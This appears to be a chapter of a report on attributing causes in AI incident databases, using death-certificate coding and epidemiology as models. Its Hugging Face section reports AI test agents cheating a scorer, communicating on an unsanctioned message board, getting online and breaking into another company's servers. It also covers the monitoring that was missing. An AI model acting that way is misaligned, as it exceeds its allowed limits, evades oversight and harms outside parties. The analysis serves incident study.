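A record based on press reports would have contained a small mistake, or at least an overstatement. Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* (2025) reported that the deepfake impersonated the chief financial officer. According to the police statement, the false finance chief made contact on WhatsApp, and the only person it names on the call is the chief executive. But the police statement in this case has hardly more detail than the news story, so someone would have to ask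 the company for more.

The harm also has to be classified carefully. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee stopping a voice-cloning victim who is about to transfer money, which they count as near harm. In the Singapore case, the first payment had already been made, so it was harm, followed by recovery. The request for US$1.4 million was at most a near harm. A record that listed only the net loss would show almost no loss at all, even though harm had occurred.

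A fraud investigator would probably put the fraudsters first, and a company's auditor would put its payment controls first. An AI regulator might ask why the tool was so easy to get. The fraudsters are the best starting point, but labelling the incident "misuse" gives the next company little to act on. In May 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) described a man who signed a non-disclosure agreement, joined a Zoom call with a deepfaked prime minister and other false officials, and then transferred at least S$4.9 million. He discovered the fraud when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet. An editor who recorded the intermediate links in both cases could see that secrecy and a group call came before each payment.

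### The break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there was no outside misuse to record.

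#### Three accounts of the causes

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They soon had a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them, so they looked for information about the scorer.

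The investigators had an AI tool classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' work was the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough because the investigators did not check the classifications in detail and thought the two motives often overlapped. Agents also influenced one another. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

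OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training had also encouraged some of the behaviour. In one example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a reward.

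OpenAI also includes its own decisions among the causes. It ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for its products, and without the monitoring of written reasoning that it used on much of its other internal work. In tests after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that the August version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

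That estimate shows when an alert would have gone out, but not how anyone would have responded. An internal team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the test and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws after an outage in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

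California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

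| Possible cause | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI | California's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' aims | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions, and to get past the scorer | Cheating on tasks |
| Impossible tasks | Yes | Yes | Not a main allegation |
| Influence of other agents | Yes | Yes | Not a main allegation |
| Training | Outside their remit | Rewarded some of the behaviour | Dangerous models, developed knowingly |
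| Safeguards and monitoring | Outside their remit | Not extended to these tests | Inadequate |
| Early warnings | Outside their remit | Response was too weak | Ignored |
| Foreseeability | Outside their remit | "Rare and unexpected confluence of events" | "Entirely foreseeable" |

The first two accounts differ less than their wording suggests. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but accepts that many agents carried on because of the scorer after they had the right answers. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that already has them. Telling the agents how the scoring worked might have removed much of their motive, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around, and so the attack could not have improved their scores.

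California and OpenAI both list missing safeguards and poorly handled warnings, but they disagree about what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27. If that is right, it is harder to call the July events rare, although many of the 80 may have been minor. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair point about blame, but it also suggests that the problem was foreseeable.

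#### The record

| Entry | Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Terminal event | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained private data |
| Intermediate links | Agents got stuck on their tasks, shared methods on a message board, took up one another's goals and got online |
| Starting point | Training rewarded some cheating; OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards and monitoring |
| Contributing conditions | Some tasks were impossible; staff did not stop the run in June; other organisations' software had unknown flaws |
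| Strength of evidence | Probable at least that the agents did it; weaker for their motives and for what monitoring would have changed |
| Undetermined | How much training mattered compared with the missing safeguards; what OpenAI's leaders knew; whether a court will accept California's claims |

The June decision could equally go in the chain, because stopping the tests for good would probably have prevented the attack. It is in Part 2 here because the tests stopped briefly in July and then resumed, so a temporary pause in June might have changed little.

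An editor working from press reports in late July would have written a much simpler record, of one AI system looking for answers. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee describing a single agent that "wasn't trying to break things", and reported that most of its 17,600 actions had failed. OpenAI had said that the models were only trying to solve the test. The roles of hundreds of other agents, the scorer and the June alert became known in August.

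The August reports also have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge these limits and stand by their conclusions. But they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so their report can't independently confirm the company's account of them.

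A researcher who works on training would probably start the causal chain with the rewarded cheating, while security staff might start it in June. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes the second view in its title and points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. This view has the advantage of identifying a specific time when somebody had evidence and could have acted on it. But fixing only the incident response would leave OpenAI with a model that still had the same tendencies.

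### Where the starting point depends on the rule

The Singapore record has the clearest starting point but the least evidence. Most of the five selection rules lead to the fraudsters, and only the rule about easiest prevention might lead to the company's payment controls. Knowing which tool the fraudsters used would greatly improve the record, but it would change the selected cause only if the tool had a broken safeguard.

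Tempe has the best evidence of the three incidents, but the starting point still depends on the rule used to choose it. A rule that selects the last person to do something wrong, or the most obvious breach of a norm, leads to Vasquez. A rule that selects the earliest recorded link leads to Uber, and one that selects the point where prevention was easiest probably does too, since Uber could have kept a second person in the car. More investigation would not settle the choice, because the two sides disagree very little about what happened.

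Under every rule, the underlying cause of the Hugging Face incident lies with OpenAI, but the type of cause differs. The event nearest the harm is the agents' own behaviour, which would count as a model flaw. The earliest link in the chain is in training. The easiest ways to prevent the harm would have been to monitor the tests or stop them in June, which are deployment choices. The choice of rule would therefore change a table of incidents by type of cause, but not a table by company.

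The combined rule suggested in the last section classifies the Singapore incident as "misuse" and the other two as "model and deployment". The Tempe crash also shows that the rule has no heading for a careless operator. Vasquez neglected her job, but that is not misuse. If Uber's software and supervision had both been sound, the rule would have classified the crash as "undetermined" even though the cause was known.

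## Counting incidents that have several causes

Editors apply a selection rule to every incident in a database, so the rule can decide which cause comes top of the annual table.

The ten invented incidents below involve up to three kinds of cause: a deployment choice (D), a model flaw (M) and a user's act (U), which may be fraud or just following bad advice. Each incident's letters are listed in order from the first cause to the last.

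| Chain | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D, M, U | 4 | Clinic lets a booking chatbot answer medical questions, its advice is wrong, patient follows it |
| M, U | 3 | Safeguard gives way to a story, user commits fraud |
| D, M | 2 | Hospital uses a scan reader on children after testing it only on adults, and it misses fractures |
| U | 1 | Fraudster cheats someone with a harmless letter that a chatbot wrote |

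Suppose the editors agree on every detail of these records and differ only in how they count them.

| Counting rule | D | M | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last cause | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Starting point | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Any mention | 6 | 9 | 8 | 23 |
| Equal shares | 2.33 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 10 |

Users come top under the first rule, deployment choices under the second and model flaws under the third. Under equal shares, model flaws and users tie. A trade body for companies that deploy AI could truthfully say that none of the ten incidents ended with a decision by its members, while a campaigner could point out that such decisions started six of them. The claim that drivers cause 94% of crashes came from a survey that used roughly the first rule.

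### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

The "any mention" row adds up to 23 because most incidents appear in it two or three times. Epidemiologists have a model in which counting an incident more than once makes sense.

In Kenneth Rothman's sufficient-component cause model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce the outcome, and each condition is a component cause. If one component is missing, that set does not produce the outcome. The chatbot's advice, the patient's trust in it and the insulin in his fridge formed such a set. Diagrams of the model show each set as a pie and each component as a slice. *The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the lamp does not light, so each is 100% responsible for the light, and the five shares of responsibility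 add up to 500%.

Incidents that need both a weak safeguard and a dishonest user work in the same way. These are invented rates of harm per 10,000 users:

| | Strong safeguard | Weak safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No misuse | 1 | 1 |
| Misuse | 1 | 10 |

Suppose there are 10 cases of harm among 10,000 people who misuse a system with a weak safeguard. There would be only 1 if the developer repaired the safeguard or if the users stopped misusing the system. Removing either factor therefore prevents 9 of the 10 cases, so each is responsible for 90%. The two shares add up to 180% because the same nine cases are counted twice, and they cannot be divided between the safeguard and the misuse using these figures.

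Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give a less extreme example, with 35 cases of disease in a hypothetical group exposed to smoking and asbestos. Of these, 21 needed both exposures, 9 needed only smoking, and 4 needed only asbestos. Removing smoking would therefore prevent 30 cases, or 86%, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71% (the paper has 61%, apparently a slip). The two percentages add up to 157%.

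Krieger (2017) criticises forcing the causes of health to add up to 100%. One example is an American website that ranks counties by health and attributes 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. A pie chart that divided AI harm between models, deployment and misuse would have the same fault if readers took each slice as the amount of harm that one remedy would prevent.

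Counting combinations avoids the problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights for whole classes of pies instead of single slices, and these weights add up to 100%. In the safeguard example, 90% of the harm would go to the combination of weak safeguard and misuse, and 10% to neither. For the ten incidents, the counts by combination are the 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the first table. An AI incident database should publish a table like this, since it counts each incident once without choosing between causes. The headings would have to stay broad to keep the table small, because three kinds of cause allow seven combinations but ten would allow 1,023.

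The strength of a component cause also depends on how common the causes it acts with are, as Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. If every system had a weak safeguard, misuse would add 9 cases per 10,000 users. If only a tenth of users had such a system, the average rate among people who misuse AI would be 1.9 per 10,000, and misuse would add just 0.9. A fall in harm from misuse could therefore come from better safeguards with no change in users' behavior, but readers of a table with a single column for misuse would credit the users.

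### What single-cause tables hide

Many statistical offices code and keep every condition on a death certificate, which is called multiple-cause coding, but their main tables use only the underlying cause. By the estimate in *Are contributory causes of death in part 2 of the death certificate*, using only the underlying cause ignores nearly 70% of the conditions recorded at death in the United States and nearly 74% in Czechia.

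Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, counted the same Australian deaths in three ways. The table gives age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people for 2015 to 2017. The last column divides each death among its causes, using a method described below.

| Condition | Underlying cause | Any mention | Weighted |
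|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 73.3 | 135.8 | 63.5 |
| Lung cancer | 32.8 | 35.7 | 27.1 |
| Diabetes | 18.5 | 64.4 | 24.0 |
| High blood pressure | 2.2 | 76.4 | 12.5 |

High blood pressure is not among the 20 leading underlying causes, but it is the fourth most frequently mentioned condition, because it contributes to many deaths attributed to another underlying cause. Lung cancer hardly changes between the first two columns, because when it appears on a certificate, it is nearly always the underlying cause.

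Like high blood pressure in deaths, a missing monitor or an overworked reviewer could contribute to hundreds of AI incidents and seldom be the starting point of one. Both are fairly easy to fix, so they are worth recording. But counts of mentions should not replace the single-cause table. Bishop and colleagues call the any-mention method useful for measuring how widely a condition is involved but "highly misleading" as a measure of mortality, because its rates add up to far more than the number of deaths.

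If editors code every cause and keep the order, anyone can later produce all four rows of the table of counting rules, whereas recovering the other causes from a record of only the selected one requires going back to the sources.

### Dividing one death between its causes

A compromise is to give each death a total weight of 1 and divide it between the causes. Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, tried three ways of doing this on all the deaths in France in 2010, of which there were about 550,000. The first scheme gives every cause an equal share. The second gives half to the underlying cause and divides the rest equally among the others. The third also gives half to the underlying cause, but divides the rest only among the conditions in Part 2. Their example is a patient with chronic obstructive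 pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease:

| Entry on the certificate | Usual method | Equal shares | Half to underlying cause | Half, rest to Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, line (a) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Chronic respiratory failure, line (b) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| COPD, line (c) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes, Part 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Dementia, Part 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

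The usual method gave a French death rate from diabetes of 19.2 per 100,000. Equal shares reduced it by 25%, the second scheme reduced it by 9%, and the third raised it by 30%. Under equal shares, diabetes is assigned only a fraction of each death it started, because the rest is assigned to the complications, and its small shares of other deaths do not make up the difference. The third scheme assigns nothing to the complications, so diabetes is assigned at least half of each death it started, plus a share of deaths whose certificates list it in Part 2. When Bishop and colleagues used the third scheme in Australia, the diabetes rate also rose by 30%.

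Piffaretti and colleagues prefer the third scheme because complications are effects of the underlying cause, not causes that somebody could have prevented separately. That is reasonable for pneumonia at the end of a long lung disease. It suits AI incidents less well, because the later links in the chain often have causes of their own. In the clinic case, the decision to let the chatbot answer medical questions did not create the flaw that made it recommend a double dose. But both are in the main chain, so the third scheme would assign the whole incident to the clinic. All the causes of the ten incidents are also in the main chain, so this scheme would reproduce the "starting point" row.

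The second scheme has a different weakness in that somebody has to choose the weight. If the starting point gets half of each incident with several causes, the ten incidents divide into 3.5 for model flaws, 3.5 for users and 3 for deployment choices. If it gets 60%, deployment choices move from last to first with 3.6, followed by model flaws with 3.4 and users with 3. No fact about the incidents favours 60% over 50%. Bishop and colleagues accept that all known weights are arbitrary, including giving 100% to the underlying cause.

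The choice of headings also affects the count. If an editor records two model flaws and one deployment choice and divides the incident equally among them, model flaws get two-thirds of it only because the editor described them in more detail. Bishop and colleagues avoid this by ignoring a second mention under the same heading, and they found that the results depend heavily on how specific the headings are. Weighted tables are most useful as a check. If a cause leads under several reasonable sets of weights, the method probably didn't create its lead.

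### Shares of fault in court

Juries also divide an event between parties in shares that add up to 100%, but they are dividing blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

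In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the other 67% on the driver, McGee. McGee had admitted he was wrong to be distracted and had settled separately with the victims' side, while Tesla maintained that its technology played no part in the crash (Fortune (2025)). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts the damages against Tesla at $42.6 million compensatory and $200 million punitive. It reports that the jury thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive.

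If the jury was right, both causes probably pass the but-for test. An attentive driver would have braked, and a system that kept its driver attentive would have had the same result. Either change would have prevented the whole crash, so by Rothman's reasoning each cause is 100% responsible. The 33% does not mean that a better Autopilot would have prevented a third of this crash, or a third of similar ones. Shares of fault add up to 100% because the court uses them to divide the damages. A database could record them in a field for legal outcomes but should not use them as causal weights.

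Legal shares can also change without any change in what McGee or the car did. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (July 2026) reported.

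For most incidents, no jury will ever divide the fault by percentage. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case about a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The terms are confidential, and no jury heard the case (凤凰网, September 2026).

### Why case records cannot give the total effect

Even perfect records of every known incident would not show how much harm AI causes overall. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes two questions about causes, "why does it happen?" and "what if?" An incident record explains why a harm happened, but the total effect of AI depends on how much harm there would have been without it, which is a "what if?" question.

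Suppose a hospital had 150 serious dosing errors a year before it bought an AI prescribing tool, and has 120 a year now. In 40 of the 120, a doctor followed a wrong suggestion from the tool. An incident database would correctly list 40 harms caused by AI. But the hospital has 30 fewer errors a year, so if nothing else changed, the tool must have prevented about 70. The database would not include those 70 because nobody reports an error that did not happen.

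Excess mortality is the equivalent calculation for deaths, and researchers used it after Hurricane Maria. WHO estimated in 2022 that there had been about 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. The larger figure includes deaths from undiagnosed infections and deaths of people who could not get treatment for other diseases. Deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as traffic deaths on quieter roads, reduce the figure.

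For a cause that is always present, such as smoking or excess weight, there is no normal year to compare with. Researchers instead combine the share of people exposed, p, with the relative risk, RR, which is how many times more common the harm is among exposed people. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives the standard formula, named after Levin:

attributable share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

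Suppose 30% of a country's clinics use an AI prescribing tool, and dosing errors are 1.5 times as common in those clinics. The share of all dosing errors attributable to the tool is then 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. If the country has 2,300 dosing errors a year, about 300 are attributable to the tool, though we can't identify which ones. If the relative risk is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the number falls by more than half, to about 130.

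#### The dispute over obesity deaths

Estimates of deaths from excess weight have also varied widely. In 2004 Ali Mokdad and colleagues at CDC estimated that poor diet and physical inactivity, mainly through excess weight, had caused 400,000 American deaths in 2000. They later corrected a calculation error and reduced the estimate to 365,000. In 2005 another CDC researcher, Katherine Flegal, and her colleagues estimated about 112,000 excess deaths from obesity. They also found about 86,000 fewer deaths than expected among people who were overweight but not obese.

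The two teams measured slightly different things, but most of the gap between their estimates came from their methods. Flegal's team used more recent national surveys, in which obesity carried a lower risk of death, and adjusted better for age. Critics replied that smoking and serious illness make people thin before they die, which makes normal weight look more dangerous than it is. Flegal's team repeated the analysis without smokers or people who died soon after the survey, and the results changed little. Their estimate seems better for that period, although not everyone accepted it. Death certificates could not have settled the disagreement, because doctors seldom list obesity on them and cannot tell whether a particular patient would have lived longer at a lower weight.

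#### What an AI estimate would need

An equivalent estimate for AI would need exposure data on how many people use a system, how much they use it, for what purpose and in which version. It would also need a comparison group of similar people who don't use the system, and a count of the harm in both groups, whether or not anyone suspected AI was involved.

The hardest part is finding a fair comparison group. People in distress may talk to chatbots more than others do, so a higher suicide rate among heavy users would not by itself show that chatbots cause suicides. The critics' objection about illness and weight is similar. One solution is to introduce a system in stages. If a hospital group gives the prescribing tool to a random half of its wards in January and the rest in July, the second half is a fair comparison for six months. For chatbots that anyone can already use, researchers would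 have to ask people about their use first and then follow them for years.

Even with good data, *Causal models in epidemiology* points out, the usual formulas miss cases that an exposure only brought forward. If a chatbot persuades someone to make a ruinous investment in March that he would otherwise have made in November, a comparison over the whole year finds no excess harm, although the chatbot contributed to the loss. Adding separate estimates can also overstate the combined share. In a worked example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, nobody has both of two exposures, and Levin's formula gives shares of 17% and 37.5% when applied to each separately. The correct share for the two together is 44%, not 54%, because each separate calculation leaves the other exposure's cases out of the total. An agency that commissioned one study of chatbots and another of scan readers could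 make the same mistake by adding the results.

### Press reports and missing denominators

Public AI incident databases have no exposure data or comparison group, and their reliance on the press can distort the mix of causes they record. Hoffmann suggests that the AIID may underrepresent integration harm, which involves no malfunction, compared with misuse, which has driven much of the recent debate. If so, a table of causes would overstate the share due to users and understate the share due to deployment choices, even before an editor applied any rule.

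The effect can change which cause ranks first. Suppose the press reports half of all incidents that involve a user's act but only a tenth of the others, because fractures missed by a scan reader are less newsworthy. The ten incidents in the database would then represent 36 actual incidents, 16 with a user's act and 20 without. If each incident is counted by its last cause, users lead model flaws by 8 to 2 in the database, although model flaws lead by 20 to 16 among all incidents.

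Counting news reports instead of incidents would make this worse. Krawczyk and colleagues say the AIID had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident. An incident with forty reports has had more coverage than one with two, but it is not necessarily more serious.

The totals also depend on what counts as one incident, which is unsettled. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family. The AIID's editors have proposed "variants" for events with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident, so that an editor can attach a repeat to an existing record. This keeps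 the list readable, but a count of records is then a poor measure of how many people were harmed. If the scan reader in one of the ten incidents missed fractures in 200 children, and every other incident harmed one person, model flaws would be the last cause for 201 of the 209 people. A database should therefore publish counts of both records and people harmed where it can.

Some harms never become countable events. Hoffmann mentions the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships. Only a comparison between groups could detect these effects, since there may be no single day when anything went wrong.

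Finally, comparing products by their incident counts requires a denominator. If one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents and 400 million users, and another has 5 incidents and 5 million users, the second has ten times as many incidents per user. But its users may talk to it for hours a day, in which case it could have fewer incidents per conversation than the first. For a tool that screens loan applications, the number of decisions would be a better denominator than the number of banks using it. Developers and deployers hold most of these figures, and a regulator could ask for them by product, version and type of use, in the same form it uses for incidents.

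## Changing the rules without creating false trends

A rise in recorded AI incidents from one year to the next may reflect more harm, more people using AI, or a change in how the editors record incidents. In mortality statistics, new coding rules have several times made a disease seem less or more common when nothing had changed for the patients, much as the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates distorted the trend in maternal deaths.

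### Pneumonia in England and Wales

Pneumonia often kills people who are already seriously ill, and doctors sometimes record it as the underlying cause. Under selection Rule 3, the forerunner of step SP6, coders had to replace pneumonia with its obvious cause if the certificate mentioned one. How often they did so depended on how broadly they interpreted "obvious".

From 1 January 1984 to 31 December 1992, the statistical office for England and Wales used its own broad interpretation of Rule 3 (ONS, 2009). If the doctor had given unspecified pneumonia, cardiac arrest or heart failure as the underlying cause, and the certificate also mentioned a major disease, coders selected the disease instead. Before 1984 and from 1993 to 2000, they kept the doctor's choice. In 2001 the office adopted ICD-10, which has a broader Rule 3, and the number of deaths attributed to pneumonia fell again.

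Suppose a doctor writes "bronchopneumonia" in Part 1 and "stroke" in Part 2. The underlying cause depends on when the patient died:

| Year of death | Underlying cause |
|---|---|
| Up to 1983 | Bronchopneumonia |
| 1984 to 1992 | Stroke |
| 1993 to 2000 | Bronchopneumonia |
| From 2001 | Probably stroke |

A minister warned Parliament in May 1985 that the new figures were not comparable with earlier ones, because the 1984 coding change had moved some deaths from bronchopneumonia to chronic conditions (Hansard (1985)). The change was reversed in 1993, and Hansard's *Pneumonia deaths*, a later written answer, puts the resulting increase in recorded pneumonia deaths at about 50%. If the reversal exactly undid the 1984 change, that change had removed about a third of recorded pneumonia deaths. Someone who saw only the chart might have credited better antibiotics for the fall and blamed hospitals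 for the rise.

The office changed several things in 1993, so it is hard to say how much of the 50% came from Rule 3 alone. ONS lists the start of automated coding, the end of enquiries to doctors for more precise causes, and a new form for coroners. After the new form, some details of accidental deaths and suicides did not reach the coders. Recorded suicides by car exhaust dropped substantially, while those by other carbon monoxide rose. The office had to recode deaths from 1993 and 1994 by hand to correct this.

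Counting every certificate that mentions pneumonia would have avoided the Rule 3 problem, because a selection rule doesn't change what the doctor wrote. *Trends in mortality rates comparing underlying-cause and multiple-cause coding* compares the two ways of counting for one English region from 1979 to 1998. National coders began routinely coding every condition only in 1993, too late to provide a steady series across either change. An AI incident database that codes all causes from the start will have a steady series even if its selection rules change.

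### The American switch to ICD-10

The United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 with deaths in 1999. To measure the effect, statisticians took deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report the results for 1,852,671 deaths, 80% of that year's total. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

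comparability ratio = deaths from the cause under the new rules / deaths from the cause under the old rules

Both counts are of the same people, so a ratio other than 1 must come from the coding. For septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, the count rose from 17,791 under ICD-9 to 21,258 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.1949, partly because ICD-10 files septic shock under septicemia, while ICD-9 treated it as an ill-defined condition. The count for viral hepatitis fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.70, mainly because ICD-10 required coders to treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions.

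A ratio close to 1 can still matter for a common cause. The ratio of 0.9858 for heart disease meant that 8,841 fewer deaths were assigned to that cause, mostly because coders now had to pass over cardiac arrest if the certificate listed anything more informative. A ratio of exactly 1 shows only that as many deaths moved into a category as moved out, and many records may still have changed category.

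Software did most of the recoding but rejected about a fifth of the year's records, more than 450,000, which then needed a person. Staff had finished only 13,703 of these in time for the report, so the sample lacked most of them. The rejects included rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery, so Anderson and colleagues published no ratios for causes with too little data. AI editors could easily repeat this mistake by double-coding only the easy records, which would leave them with no ratio for disputed ones, where a new rule probably matters most.

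### Working a ratio through a trend

To compare years on either side of a change, CDC multiplies the old rate by the comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* applies this method to the state's septicemia deaths. The adjusted figure for 1998 is 379, which implies an original count of about 317. The actual figure for 1999 is 376.

| | 1998 | 1999 | Change |
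|---|---|---|---|
| As coded at the time | About 317 | 376 | Up 19% |
| 1998 multiplied by 1.1949 | 379 | 376 | Down 1% |

After the adjustment, the apparent epidemic of septicemia disappears. The department gives a range of 375.3 to 382.7 for the adjusted count and concludes that mortality did not change substantially. That conclusion is reasonable, but the range is too narrow to test it. It covers only the uncertainty in the ratio and leaves out chance variation between years, which can easily move a count of this size by 20 or more.

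The ratio is also national. CDC cautions against applying it to a single age group, race or sex, because groups die of different things and their true ratios may differ. A state's ratio could differ for the same reason. If the maintainers of an AI incident database calculated one ratio for all incidents, they should be just as careful about applying it to deepfakes or self-driving cars alone.

Double coding can be done on a smaller scale than in the United States. The British office coded a 25% sample of 1978 deaths under both ICD-8 and ICD-9, and later coded all deaths from 1999 under both ICD-9 and ICD-10. When it changed only its software in 2014, it double-coded 38,718 deaths. ONS (2014) found that 95% stayed in the same chapter of the classification, but deaths from mental and behavioural disorders, which include dementia, rose by 7.0%. After a later software change, ONS again told users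 to apply comparability ratios to any series that spanned the change.

### How AI records could show false trends

In the guide that AIID editors now use (version 2, dated 1 October 2026), Atherton and McGregor warn that the counts on pages for companies, systems and groups reflect current tagging practice and may change after a cleanup. Suppose one company has two pages because of a spelling difference, with 20 incidents on one and 15 on the other. When an editor merges them, the company's count rises from 20 to 35 at once. Editors cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface, so a researcher who wants the old figure needs a dated copy of the database.

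The new guide could also create a false trend. It adds tags for AI agents and coding assistants, among others, and new incidents should have a system tag wherever the evidence supports one. Editors who open an older record for some other reason do not have to add the missing tags, which is a sensible way to save time. But suppose there were 30 incidents with agents in each of two years, and editors tagged 10 of the earlier ones and all 30 of the later ones. A chart of tagged incidents would show a tripling, although the actual number had not changed.

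There may not be a clean break at 1 October either. Atherton and McGregor say the new version reflects editorial practice that had developed over time, so editors were presumably already following parts of it. A researcher could look for when practice changed by checking when particular tags first became common.

No classification scheme covers the whole AI Incident Database (AIID), so a label may seem to become more common only because of which years annotators have covered. Updating an old list of technologies keeps new incidents from being filed under "other", but Sidhu and colleagues point out that constant revision would make it impossible to compare years.

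Splitting a category disrupts trends less than redrawing its boundaries. ICD-9 had one code for a heart attack and ICD-10 has six, depending on the site, but statisticians can add the six together to continue the old series. American statisticians had more trouble with accidents, because their old list of headings combined them with the adverse effects of treatment and the new list did not. They had to rebuild the new headings from ICD-9 codes before they could compare the two lists fairly. An AI database could therefore split "chatbot" into "chatbot without tools" and "agent", and keep the total. It should also record technology and cause in separate fields, so that it doesn't have to redefine "deployment choice" when a new kind of model appears.

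### One failure or twelve

A database's totals can also change when its editors change what counts as one incident. Suppose a company's robotaxis stop in front of fire engines on twelve nights, seven in one city and five in another, because of the same fault. That is one incident if editors count by fault, two if they count by city and twelve if they count by night. If they switch from counting by fault to counting by night, the company's record will look twelve times worse, even though its cars are no more likely to block a fire engine than before.

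By default, the AIID treats such repeats as variants of a known incident, but editors may make one a separate incident if combining the events would hide differences in place, people or response. The new guide also allows a record for a whole campaign alongside records for notable events within it, so a fraud campaign with three well-documented victims could produce four records. These choices can help readers find a particular case, but they also make the number of records depend partly on editors' habits.

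A comparability ratio would be a poor remedy here, because one fleet with a persistent fault could determine the ratio for every robotaxi incident. A safer method is to record each known event in its own row, with its date and place, and group the rows into incidents afterwards, so that anyone can regroup them under an old or new rule. For harms with thousands of events, such as wrong benefit decisions, the database could store a count instead of separate rows.

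### What to do when the rules change

Suppose a database has always put model flaws ahead of deployment choices when it selects an underlying cause, and decides to reverse the order from January 2027. Before the change, its editors take 200 random incidents from 2026 and code them under both rules:

| Underlying cause | Old rule | New rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flaw | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
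| Deployment choice | 20 | 50 | 2.50 |
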